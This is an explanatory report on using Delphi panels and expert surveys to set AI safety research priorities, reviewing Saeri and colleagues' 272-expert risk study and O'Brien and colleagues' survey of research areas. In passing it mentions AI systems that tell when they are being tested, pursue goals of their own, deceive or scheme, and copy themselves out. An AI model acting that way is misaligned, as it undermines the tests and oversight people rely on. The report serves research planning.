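# Expert panels for setting research priorities between AI developers and AI safety researchers

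## What these panels are and the problem they address

An expert panel is a group of people chosen for their knowledge of a subject, whose answers an organiser combines by a stated procedure. Doctors use such panels to write clinical guidelines, and forecasters have used them since the early Cold War. Panels also offer a way to compare what AI developers and AI safety researchers think deserves work first. The developers work at companies that build general-purpose AI, meaning models that can take on many kinds of task. The safety researchers study how such models cause harm and how to prevent it. The most elaborate kind of panel is the Delphi study, whose members answer the same questions anonymously in two or more rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

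### Why research priorities need coordinating

Safety research draws on a small pool of people. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that outside experts grade AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They would prefer more than 20 graders, but warn that a very large sample will often be infeasible because relevant expertise is scarce and grading takes time. They mention this as a practical constraint and don't measure the size of the field. Still, if specialists are hard to recruit for grading, they are harder to recruit for a research programme that lasts years, and a person who spends those years on one problem can't spend them on others.

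Information is also scarce and unevenly spread. Developer companies (the companies that build general-purpose AI) hold unreleased models and unpublished test results. Alaga and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to know even whether a company has put its own safety policy into practice. Companies also increasingly use AI systems internally to oversee other AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international conference (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). An outside researcher may therefore rank a problem low because she has never seen it happen, or high because she does not know that a company has already fixed it. Company staff, in turn, may not know what university groups are working on.

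So each group plans around a guess about what the other will do. For example, models that can tell when they are being tested produce test results that are hard to trust. A university group might leave this problem to the companies because they have the newest models, while the companies might leave it to the universities because they have more freedom to publish. Then nobody does the work, even though everyone thinks it's important. If each group instead assumes the other won't work on the problem, both end up doing the same work.

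Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while society at large gets the benefit. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of the resulting work often benefits every party and weakens their competitive positions little or not at all. The two claims are compatible because Saeri and colleagues have in mind precautions that put a company at a disadvantage, such as restricting a model's dangerous capabilities, whereas a method for testing models loses little of its value to a company when a rival has it too. Research priorities are therefore one of the easier things for competitors to discuss, though a company may still keep quiet about problems it has found in its own models.

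### Two meanings of "aligning expectations"

Aligning the two groups' expectations can mean getting them to agree on which problems come first, or helping each group know accurately what the other thinks, which is possible without agreement.

Let *d* be the average rating that developers give a problem, *s* the average rating that safety researchers give it, and *p* the developers' average guess at *s*. The disagreement between the groups is |*d* − *s*|, and the developers' misperception is |*p* − *s*|. The safety researchers' misperception is defined the same way, using their guess at *d*. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, developers rate a problem 2.5, safety researchers rate it 4.5, and developers guess 4.4. The groups disagree by two points, but the developers' guess is off by only a tenth of a point. If the safety researchers guess equally well, they know that the companies are unlikely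 to take up the problem, and they can look for money to work on it themselves. Now suppose that both groups rate a problem 4 and each believes the other rates it 2. Neither group knows that they agree, and this stands in the way of joint work. Publishing the two averages would help more than persuasion in this case.

To measure agreement between the groups, an organiser has to report their ratings separately. To measure misperception, the organiser must also ask each group to predict the other's answers, which an ordinary Delphi study does not do. Organisers usually pool the ratings. Saeri and colleagues, whose study of 272 experts is the largest example of the method discussed here, sent members the panel's aggregated answers. Members could see what the panel as a whole thought, but not what the company employees on it thought. Pooling was reasonable for a study of which risks are worst,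 but it hides how developers' views compare with those of safety researchers.

### Developers, safety researchers and experts

In this report, "AI developer" means a person who works at a company that develops AI. The literature often uses the term for the company itself. For example, Saeri and colleagues report that experts held "general-purpose AI developers" highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks in their study. They mean organisations that create general-purpose models, so the finding does not assess individual engineers.

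A safety researcher studies how to prevent harm from AI, inside or outside a developer company, so safety researchers and developers overlap. For example, contributors to the 2026 Singapore agenda, a list of safety research priorities, include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which build AI models. Anyone who compares the two groups has to decide how to classify these people, and the decision can change the result. Counting them only as developers will make developers look more worried about safety than most of them may be, while counting them only as safety researchers has the opposite effect. It seems cleanest to report them as a third group, because they have inside knowledge of the models but much the same research interests as safety researchers outside the companies.

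"Expert" is a broader term than "AI developer" or "AI safety researcher". Saeri and colleagues applied it to anyone with substantial knowledge, experience or research contributions concerning harms from AI. Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions, and they included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as technical researchers. Members said which of the 24 risks they knew about and, for most questions, rated only those. 163 people claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems and 34 in environmental harm. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy with 29 experts, used different criteria and admitted people who had published on digital policy or who worked in the relevant units of the European Commission.

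These definitions determine what we can learn from a panel. Saeri and colleagues report the type of employer for 227 members, of whom nine worked at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. Nine people are too few to represent developers in a comparison with any other group, even if the study is sound for its own purpose.

### How a Delphi study runs

The organiser first chooses the panel. Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, took nominations from those who accepted, let experts put themselves forward through a public form, and approached people through professional networks. They used screening questions at the start of the survey to enforce the entry rules.

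The panel next needs a list of items to rate. Some organisers let members propose them in an open first round, while others take them from earlier work. Saeri and colleagues used an existing classification that condenses 1,725 documented risks into 24 kinds, and tested the questionnaire on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in. The draft set the lower bound of a "catastrophic" financial loss at $10 billion, but the test showed that some AI-related risks already exceeded that, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. The test did not fix a problem with rating risks to the welfare of AI systems themselves. The scale of harms had no place for harm to an AI system, so members read the question in different ways, which further rounds would not have fixed, and the researchers left those ratings out of their main figures.

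The choice of items also affects whether a panel's ratings can guide research priorities. Importance is how much solving a problem would reduce harm, and tractability is how far a given sum of money would advance the work. A problem can score high on importance and low on tractability. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was and who should deal with it, but they state that they did not ask how tractable it was to reduce. Their ranking of risks therefore cannot be used as a ranking of research projects. Casper and colleagues judge that the science of preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material is comparatively mature, and that the bottleneck is in common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A panel that rated only the harm of this material might send money to basic research instead of to these needs.

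In the first round, each member rates every item alone and gives reasons. In Saeri and colleagues' study, for example, experts rated the severity of each risk by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought a risk would probably be minor but might be disastrous could put 70 points on "minor" and 10 on "catastrophic", which a single rating would not have allowed. The experts did this twice for each risk, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take cost-effective precautions.

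The organiser then sends the members a summary of their answers, called the panel feedback, which may consist of numbers, written reasons or both. Saeri and colleagues sent charts of the ratings, the members' anonymous comments, and a digest of those comments written with the help of a language model. In the digest for the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own, some members expected substantial to severe harm by 2030, while others held that AI has only the goals that people put into it. Condensing such a dispute takes judgement, since the organiser decides how much room to give a minority view. Sending the full comments with the digest lets members check the organiser's summary.

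After seeing the summary, members answer again and may change their ratings. Older practice asked more of dissenters. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a sequence of four questionnaires in which the organiser calculates the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and invites members outside it to defend or rethink their answers. In Saeri and colleagues' study, everyone could give reasons, whatever their answer. The second and third rounds each came a month after the previous one, with members' earlier answers already filled in to save effort.

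The organiser's stopping rule may end the exercise after a fixed number of rounds, when answers stop changing, or when they reach a consensus threshold (the level of agreement that counts as consensus). Saeri and colleagues stopped after three rounds, which 214 of the 272 members completed. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, on five-point scales, their threshold required at least 90 per cent of answers to lie within one point of the median (the middle answer) and a sufficient share to fall exactly on it. With 100 experts and a median of 4, at least 90 must answer 3, 4 or 5. Without the second requirement, a panel split evenly among those three answers would count as agreed.

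The paper gives two thresholds for that share, more than 60 per cent in its methods section and more than 50 per cent in its supplement, so an item with 55 per cent of answers on the median counts as agreed only under the second. Because such small differences can change which items a study reports as agreed, organisers do best to fix the threshold before they see any answers.

The last step is to write the report, which should cover disagreements as carefully as agreements. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings whose median was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 per cent of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". Experts may be more certain about extreme cases. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, because experts who consider a case extreme must all give it the top rating, even if they disagree about how extreme it is.

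### Where the method came from, and its relatives

The Delphi method comes from RAND, an American research organisation that worked for the US Air Force in the early Cold War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts, through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. They asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the narrower range was nearer the truth. RAND later published *Delphi Assessment* by Sackman (1974), one of the method's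 harshest critics, who called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. RAND has not abandoned the method, and *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) provides a manual for running such studies and a tool for judging their quality.

Four other procedures resemble a Delphi study and often compete with it:

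- In a one-round survey, members answer once and never see the others' answers before giving their own.
- At a drafting conference, participants work openly on a common text, as more than 100 people from 11 countries did for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which its writers revised several times after comments in writing and in person.
- In a real-time Delphi there are no rounds: members log in to a website, see the current spread of answers at once and change their own as often as they like until the organiser closes it.
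- In a nominal group meeting, members gather in one room, write down their ideas alone, present them in turn, discuss them and then vote privately.

Organisers also mix these forms. Alaga and colleagues propose a "Delphi study" for grading company safety policies, with a workshop between the first and revised grades where members debate their reasons. The written answers stay anonymous, but members who defend a grade aloud reveal that it is theirs. Alaga and colleagues warn that members may then move towards the views of the leading experts rather than the strongest arguments.

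## The case for anonymous panels that answer in several rounds

Supporters of the Delphi method point to problems that tend to arise in meetings. When twelve researchers from companies and universities meet to decide which safety problem should get money first, the most senior person or the best talker can steer the discussion, and people who have defended a view aloud don't like to drop it. Psychologists use the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' knowledge and what it actually achieves. Rowe and Wright (1996), who have run and reviewed experiments on the method, describe structured procedures such as Delphi as one response to process loss.

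### How anonymity, reasons and repetition should help

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, argue that people who answer a questionnaire privately can judge an idea on its merits rather than on the standing of its proposer. These respondents also feel less pressure from a dominant colleague or the majority, and they can change their minds without losing face because the other members don't know their earlier answers.

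On a panel that mixes developers and safety researchers, loyalty to an employer may matter more than rank. Suppose an engineer privately thinks her company's safeguards against biological misuse are weak, but the company has publicly described them as sufficient. In a meeting with competitors, and perhaps with someone from her company's policy team, she has good reason to keep quiet. On an anonymous form, she can rate the problem 5 out of 5 and explain why. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument about their own panel, some of whose members may have held posts in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They think that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limited the influence of those interests.

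Anonymity removes the pressure of being watched, but an engineer who has spent years at a company may still sincerely share its view of which problems matter. Anonymity also prevents readers from discounting an answer from someone with a stake in it. An organiser can get round this second problem by recording each member's type of employer and reporting the groups separately, as long as each group is large enough that colleagues can't guess who gave which answer.

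The argument for written reasons is that members know different things. In Saeri and colleagues' study, one member explained why the firms that supply computing power bear some responsibility for discrimination by AI systems: many software developers just switch on the bias detection that comes with their cloud service and trust it to work. Another was surprised that so few colleagues thought the arts and recreation sector vulnerable to toxic content, and pointed to a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbots. Members who were unaware of these points could then take them into account, which they could not have done from a chart of ratings alone. A panel whose members share the same training and sources therefore has little to gain from exchanging reasons, and Rowe and Wright recommend mixing specialities.

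Their 1996 experiment supports the emphasis on reasons. People who saw others' reasons, but no averages, improved their forecasts more between rounds than people who saw only averages or nothing. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their answers, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth.

Repeating the questions can also clear up disagreements caused by wording. Suppose a panel must rate, from 1 to 5, how far $10 million would advance work on detecting deception by AI models. One member takes "detecting" to mean catching some cases in a laboratory and answers 4. Another takes it to mean ruling out deception in a product with millions of users and answers 1. The two may hold the same view of the science. If their written reasons reveal the two interpretations, the organiser can define the term before the next round so that both can answer the same question.

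Something similar came up in the 272-expert study, over the risk that AI works less well for some groups than for others. After reading two colleagues' comments, a member asked whether "harm" meant all the harm such a system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The member gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some patients' kidneys look healthier than they are, which keeps those patients from getting transplants. An answer could move by a whole level on the study's scale of harm depending on whether it counted all the resulting deaths or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. The exchange exposed the ambiguity, but an organiser has to reword the question to remove it.

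Answers that draw closer together don't prove that the process has worked, because members may drift towards the middle. A better test is whether the final answers are nearer to the truth.

### The evidence on accuracy

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining opinions. Some used a "statistical group", the average answer of people who never exchange views, and others used ordinary meetings. Their 2001 chapter examined the individual studies and included comparisons with nominal group meetings, in which members discuss their answers face to face but give them privately.

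| Alternative to Delphi | Studies where Delphi did better | No clear difference | Studies where Delphi did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate individuals | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary meeting | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Nominal group meeting | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Another study compared Delphi groups with ordinary meetings and found that the Delphi groups were more accurate on general knowledge questions but less accurate on forecasts.

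The 12-to-2 count favouring Delphi over plain averages is weaker evidence than it looks. Only five of the 12 favourable studies found a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that chance could explain. The remaining two found an advantage only under some conditions. In one, the rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would.

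A rough calculation shows that the result depends heavily on these partial successes. If Delphi made no difference and each study were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 77 tries. If we count only the five significant results and the two losses, a split at least that lopsided would occur nearly half the time. The partial successes all favor Delphi, so it would be wrong to throw them out, but it would also be wrong to count all twelve results as clear wins.

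Some studies also appear in more than one of the three comparisons. In a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, Delphi groups did worse than plain averages, ordinary meetings and nominal group meetings. On seven of the experiment's eight questions, the Delphi groups' final answers were less accurate than their first ones.

The comparison with nominal groups suggests that much of the benefit comes from structure, especially from having people answer privately, rather than from keeping them apart. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review likewise found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Delphi's clearest advantage over a nominal group may be that it is cheaper and easier to schedule, since nobody has to travel or find a free date.

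These results may not carry over fully to real panels. Many of the experiments used students, and some asked them almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Someone with no idea of the answer can only move towards the average of other people's guesses. Most experiments also showed members only a mean or median, without reasons. Real experts who exchange arguments might gain more than these students did, and there is slight evidence for this. Rowe and Wright recount that Jolson and Rossow (1971) tested panels of naval personnel and of staff from a computing company. Accuracy rose over the rounds when the questions came from the members' own field and fell when they did not.

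That result favours letting members rate only what they know, as Saeri and colleagues did. But those members judged their own expertise, and such self-ratings are unreliable. Rowe and Wright cite two studies that seemed to find some validity in self-ratings and four that found no relationship with objective measures.

The experiments provide even less evidence about loyalty to an employer. Students have no company to protect, so experiments on them can't show whether anonymity frees company staff to speak. That part of the case for Delphi is plausible but not demonstrated.

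Sackman, the RAND critic, went further in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He measured ordinary Delphi studies against the standards that the American Psychological Association and similar bodies had set for questionnaires and experiments, and questioned many of the method's basic assumptions. Rowe and Wright accept much of this kind of criticism. They complain that researchers have cared little about how they conduct the method, and they accept that, on a harsh reading, the experiments tested different techniques and reveal little about Delphi itself. They prefer a softer reading, in which the variants are acceptable forms of one poorly specified technique. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, an editorial accompanying the 1999 review, points out that few studies have tested the method's validity.

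Based on this literature, Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 experts and, in general, three structured rounds. Two experiments with groups of three to 11 people found no clear effect of size on accuracy. Accuracy peaked in the third round in one study and in the fourth in another. An organiser therefore doesn't need hundreds of people to get a good average, but comparing developers with safety researchers requires a larger panel, because each group must be large enough to give a stable average of its own.

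A deeper problem with applying these findings to research priorities is that experimenters can check an estimate of Jupiter's diameter or a forecast of a football match, but they can't look up the right order of safety problems. Part of a priority rating is like a forecast. For example, somebody could eventually check whether $10 million would produce a reliable test for deception within three years, so the evidence on accuracy is relevant to that question. But how to weigh a small chance of mass death against certain damage to many people's livelihoods is a question of values, and it is unclear what it would mean for a panel to answer it more accurately.

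### A panel that ranked research questions

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used Delphi techniques to set research priorities for AI forecasting. Of the 32 experts invited from economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting and related methods, 15 took part: five from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofit organisations and two from governments.

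The study began with an open questionnaire that asked whether forecasting AI progress is or could be a well-defined field, which questions researchers should put first, which methods they should use, and what they were neglecting. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped related ones and put the result in an online document, where members could comment anonymously. The resulting list had nearly 40 questions and about 30 methods. Twelve of the 15 members then rated each entry from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

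Nobody rated the entries a second time after seeing the scores, so this was an open questionnaire followed by a vote, not a full Delphi study. Members' only chance to react to each other was in the online document, where they left two minor comments. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether sharing reasons spreads knowledge or whether repeated rounds clear up misunderstandings.

It does show the value of asking about importance and feasibility separately. The experts thought it was important to study both how best to validate forecasts of AI progress (4.62) and how effective long-term forecasting can be (4.10), but they rated validation as much more feasible to study (3.84, compared with 2.13).

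The scores also show how little a small panel can settle. Eight people rated the importance of validation, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of 0.74. Nine rated the importance of the long-term question, with a standard deviation of 0.93. The standard error of an average, which indicates how much it would vary by chance from one set of raters to another, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters:

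- For validation it is 0.74/√8, or about 0.26.
- For long-term forecasting it is 0.93/√9 = 0.31.
- For the gap between the two averages it is √(0.26² + 0.31²), or about 0.41.

The gap in importance is 0.52, not much more than its standard error, so another dozen experts might well have reversed the order. The gap in feasibility is 1.71, about four times its standard error of 0.42, and is much less likely to be luck. The calculation treats the two sets of ratings as independent, which is only roughly true because many of the same people gave both. The runner-up in importance, on how to use forecasts to inform decision makers, came 0.08 below validation, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with eight raters.

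Many ratings were missing. The organisers had let panel members skip entries to keep them in the study, and more skipped than expected. Some methods received only two ratings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't know why members left blanks. An expert may have felt unqualified, found the question badly worded, or run out of patience, and each reason would call for a different correction.

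The organisers' own judgement also shaped the outcome. They ordered the list largely by how many first-round answers touched on each topic, so members saw popular topics near the top before rating anything, which may have influenced the scores. The researchers then turned the ratings into an agenda. They acknowledge that the results did not lead directly to concrete proposals, so they drew on their own expertise and filled gaps they noticed. For example, they recommend that motivated researchers give literature reviews the highest priority. The panel had rated literature reviews highly for feasibility, at 4.43, but only slightly above the average method for importance.

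All 17 people who declined to take part had published on the subject, but five of the 15 participants had not and were building forecasting platforms instead. The agenda may therefore lean towards what practitioners need. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider this tolerable for an exploratory document, which seems fair as long as nobody treats the averages as the view of the whole field.

### A panel of 272 experts on the risks of AI

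Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, ran a three-round study on a different scale in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

Their 24 risks run from discrimination and fraud to environmental damage, mass unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The experts judged each risk over five years, to September 2030, under two scenarios, "business as usual" (no further precautions specific to AI) and "pragmatic mitigations" (cost-effective ones). They had a table of harms that defined each of the five levels in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance,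 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

An expert's 100 points can be condensed into one number. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of points that an expert gives to the levels from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), the expected severity is

1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅.

Suppose one expert puts 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points on the five levels, which gives an expected severity of 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.75 = 3.15. Another puts 85 points on level 3 and 15 on level 4, which gives 2.55 + 0.60 = 3.15 as well. The expected severity is the same, but the first expert sees a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and the second sees none. It therefore helps that Saeri and colleagues report the average chance of catastrophe next to the average severity.

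These are their figures for the five risks with the highest severity. The severity scores belong to business as usual, and the ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
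| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether people misuse them or the system itself goes wrong. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead. The five differ by only 0.05 points in severity, so we can learn almost nothing from their order. The chance of catastrophe varies more, but the intervals still overlap.

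The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Under pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 per cent in either scenario. When all members picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent and power centralisation second with 24 per cent. These picks did not always match the severity scores.

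The figure of 21.5 per cent covers financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as the deaths of a million people. Such a loss is presumably far more likely, so the figure is not the panel's estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people. Readers also cannot add or multiply the 24 figures to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks are probably correlated. A race between companies, for example, makes several of the other risks worse. The researchers did not ask the panel to estimate that overall chance.

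The members also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of organisations and people are to each risk, and how responsible each is for dealing with it. They judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. They gave the same high marks for responsibility to the companies that build general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the public scored only 2 or 3. But a single responsibility rating covered who ought to act, who has the skills to act, and who causes the harm. A regulator might have a strong duty to deal with deceptive models but no means of studying them, so a funder can't tell from a high score whom to pay for the research.

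### What counts as consensus in the 272-expert study

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus threshold only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. They considered a threshold unsuitable for severity, where members gave whole distributions. The headline ranking of risks is therefore an average of views that differ, sometimes sharply, especially on how likely the catastrophic outcomes are.

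The paper's two versions of the threshold can disagree about the same answers. Suppose that 50 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for some risk:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 0 | 2 | 12 | 28 | 8 |

With 50 ratings in order, the median lies between the 25th and the 26th. The scores of 2 and 3 take up the first 14 places and the scores of 4 the next 28, so the median is 4. All but the two experts who answered 2 are within one point of it, so 48 out of 50 (96 per cent) are in range, which meets the requirement of 90 per cent. Only 28 out of 50 (56 per cent) are exactly on the median. That passes the rule in the supplement, which requires more than 50 per cent, but fails the rule in the main text, which requires more than 60 per cent. The item would have passed both if three of the experts who answered 3 had answered 4.

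The chart notes in the supplement list only the requirement that 90 per cent lie within one point, which even an evenly split panel can meet. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can apply one rule to every item and see which ones change.

Even the strictest version counts an item as agreed when up to 10 per cent of the panel answer more than a point away from the median. Staff of frontier companies made up about 4 per cent of the members whose employer is known. If they made up the same share of those who rated an item, they could all reject the majority view and the item would still count as agreed.

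### From ranked risks to research priorities

The study's experts know the risks well but have no record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers found their results broadly consistent, to within a factor of ten, with estimates on forecasting platforms. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a threshold of around 800 million deaths instead of one million. The study had no comparison group that answered only once or met face to face, so it can't show whether its three rounds improved the judgements.

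Other limitations come from the questions. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid steering the experts, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The category of weapons and cyberattacks includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal using an ordinary chatbot, and research on one may do nothing to address the other.

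Most importantly, the study ranked risks and responsibility, not research projects, and did not ask which mitigations work. Its two scenarios show how far the experts expect each risk to fall under pragmatic mitigations, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the differences. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls from 16.6 to 7 per cent, or by nearly three fifths, while for power centralisation it falls from 18 to 11 per cent, or by about two fifths. The experts may think some risks are more tractable, but they may also have assumed that work on them is already under way. A risk that starts higher also has more room to fall, and comparing proportions corrects only for this.

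Even if tractability explained the whole difference, it would only reflect how easily governments and companies could apply precautions available now. A risk that falls steeply with these precautions may need regulation or money for adoption more than new science. Research may be most valuable for a risk that barely falls, because nobody yet has a precaution to apply. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to rate possible mitigations on effectiveness and tractability.

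## The case for one-round surveys and jointly written agendas

Experts have rated research projects on importance and tractability, but in a single round rather than in a Delphi study. One-round surveys and jointly written agendas both take less work to organise than a Delphi study. However, a funder would want to know what each leaves out, which is the feedback between rounds for a survey and the ratings for an agenda.

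### What a single round offers

One-round surveys are faster than multi-round panels. Saeri and colleagues took three months to lead their panel through three rounds. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts in under two weeks, and the median respondent took 11 minutes. An organiser can repeat a survey that short every few months, which is useful when new problems appear faster than researchers can finish a long study.

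The other advantage is that the answers stay independent. Suppose *n* experts rate the same problem, their errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

With 16 experts, σ = 1 and no correlation, the average is typically off by √(1/16) = 0.25 points. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, it is off by √(5.5/16) = 0.59, about the same as for three independent experts. Showing members each other's answers can raise ρ, since they may all move towards the same mistaken colleague. It can also lower σ, because members learn from each other. The experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed give somewhat more support to the second effect.

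A single round doesn't guarantee independence either. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers share errors before anyone surveys them. Schuett and colleagues also held an hour-long online workshop for the experts they had invited while their survey was still open. Twenty-one attended to discuss how companies could create and implement safety practices, so some may have answered the survey after hearing the others' views.

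The first round of a Delphi study also collects independent answers, and an organiser can publish them separately. The case for stopping after one round is therefore mostly that it costs less. The main objection is that members never have to consider each other's reasons, and that two experts who read a question differently won't discover that they did.

### A survey of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ranked technical safety research with a one-round survey. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 53 experts in universities, companies and non-profit organisations between December 2024 and March 2025. They had listed 105 research areas in 20 categories, mainly from published overviews, and revised the list with help from about 15 specialists. Each expert chose the categories that matched their expertise and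 rated the areas in them, which produced 546 assessments, or an average of 5.2 per area.

The experts rated each area by saying how far they agreed with two statements, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
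- **Tractability:** an extra, targeted investment of about $10 million over two years would bring significant and measurable progress on the area's underlying challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score", with a maximum of 25. Multiplying is reasonable if partial progress on a problem brings a proportional benefit. If solving the problem would prevent an amount of harm *B*, and $10 million gets researchers a fraction *f* of the way there, the money prevents roughly *f* × *B*. An area with a high *B* and an *f* near zero is then a poor use of $10 million.

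These are the ten areas with the highest scores, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
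| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring and testing groups of interacting agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of interacting agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
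| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Most of the highest-ranked topics involve testing and monitoring, while the theory of why neural networks learn ranks near the bottom. The study of how training algorithms move through the space of possible models scored lowest, at 4.67.

Some areas scored high on importance but much lower on tractability, and most of them concern security:

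| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Checking the hardware and software that AI companies buy in | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Encrypting weights and managing the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in sealed-off computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |

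These ratings mean that the experts doubted $10 million over two years would achieve much, not that the problems are unsolvable. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for this kind of work. Partial progress may also be worth less in security than elsewhere, since a thief needs only one way in. A funder with $100 million would have wanted the experts to rate tractability at that budget too.

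### How little it takes to change the ranking

Forecasting emergent abilities came first because three people gave it the top mark for importance. If a fourth had answered 3, the average would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 3)/4 = 4.50 and the promise score 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13. It would have dropped from first place to joint fourth with testing for cyberattack abilities. It would have lost first place even if the fourth answer had been 4.

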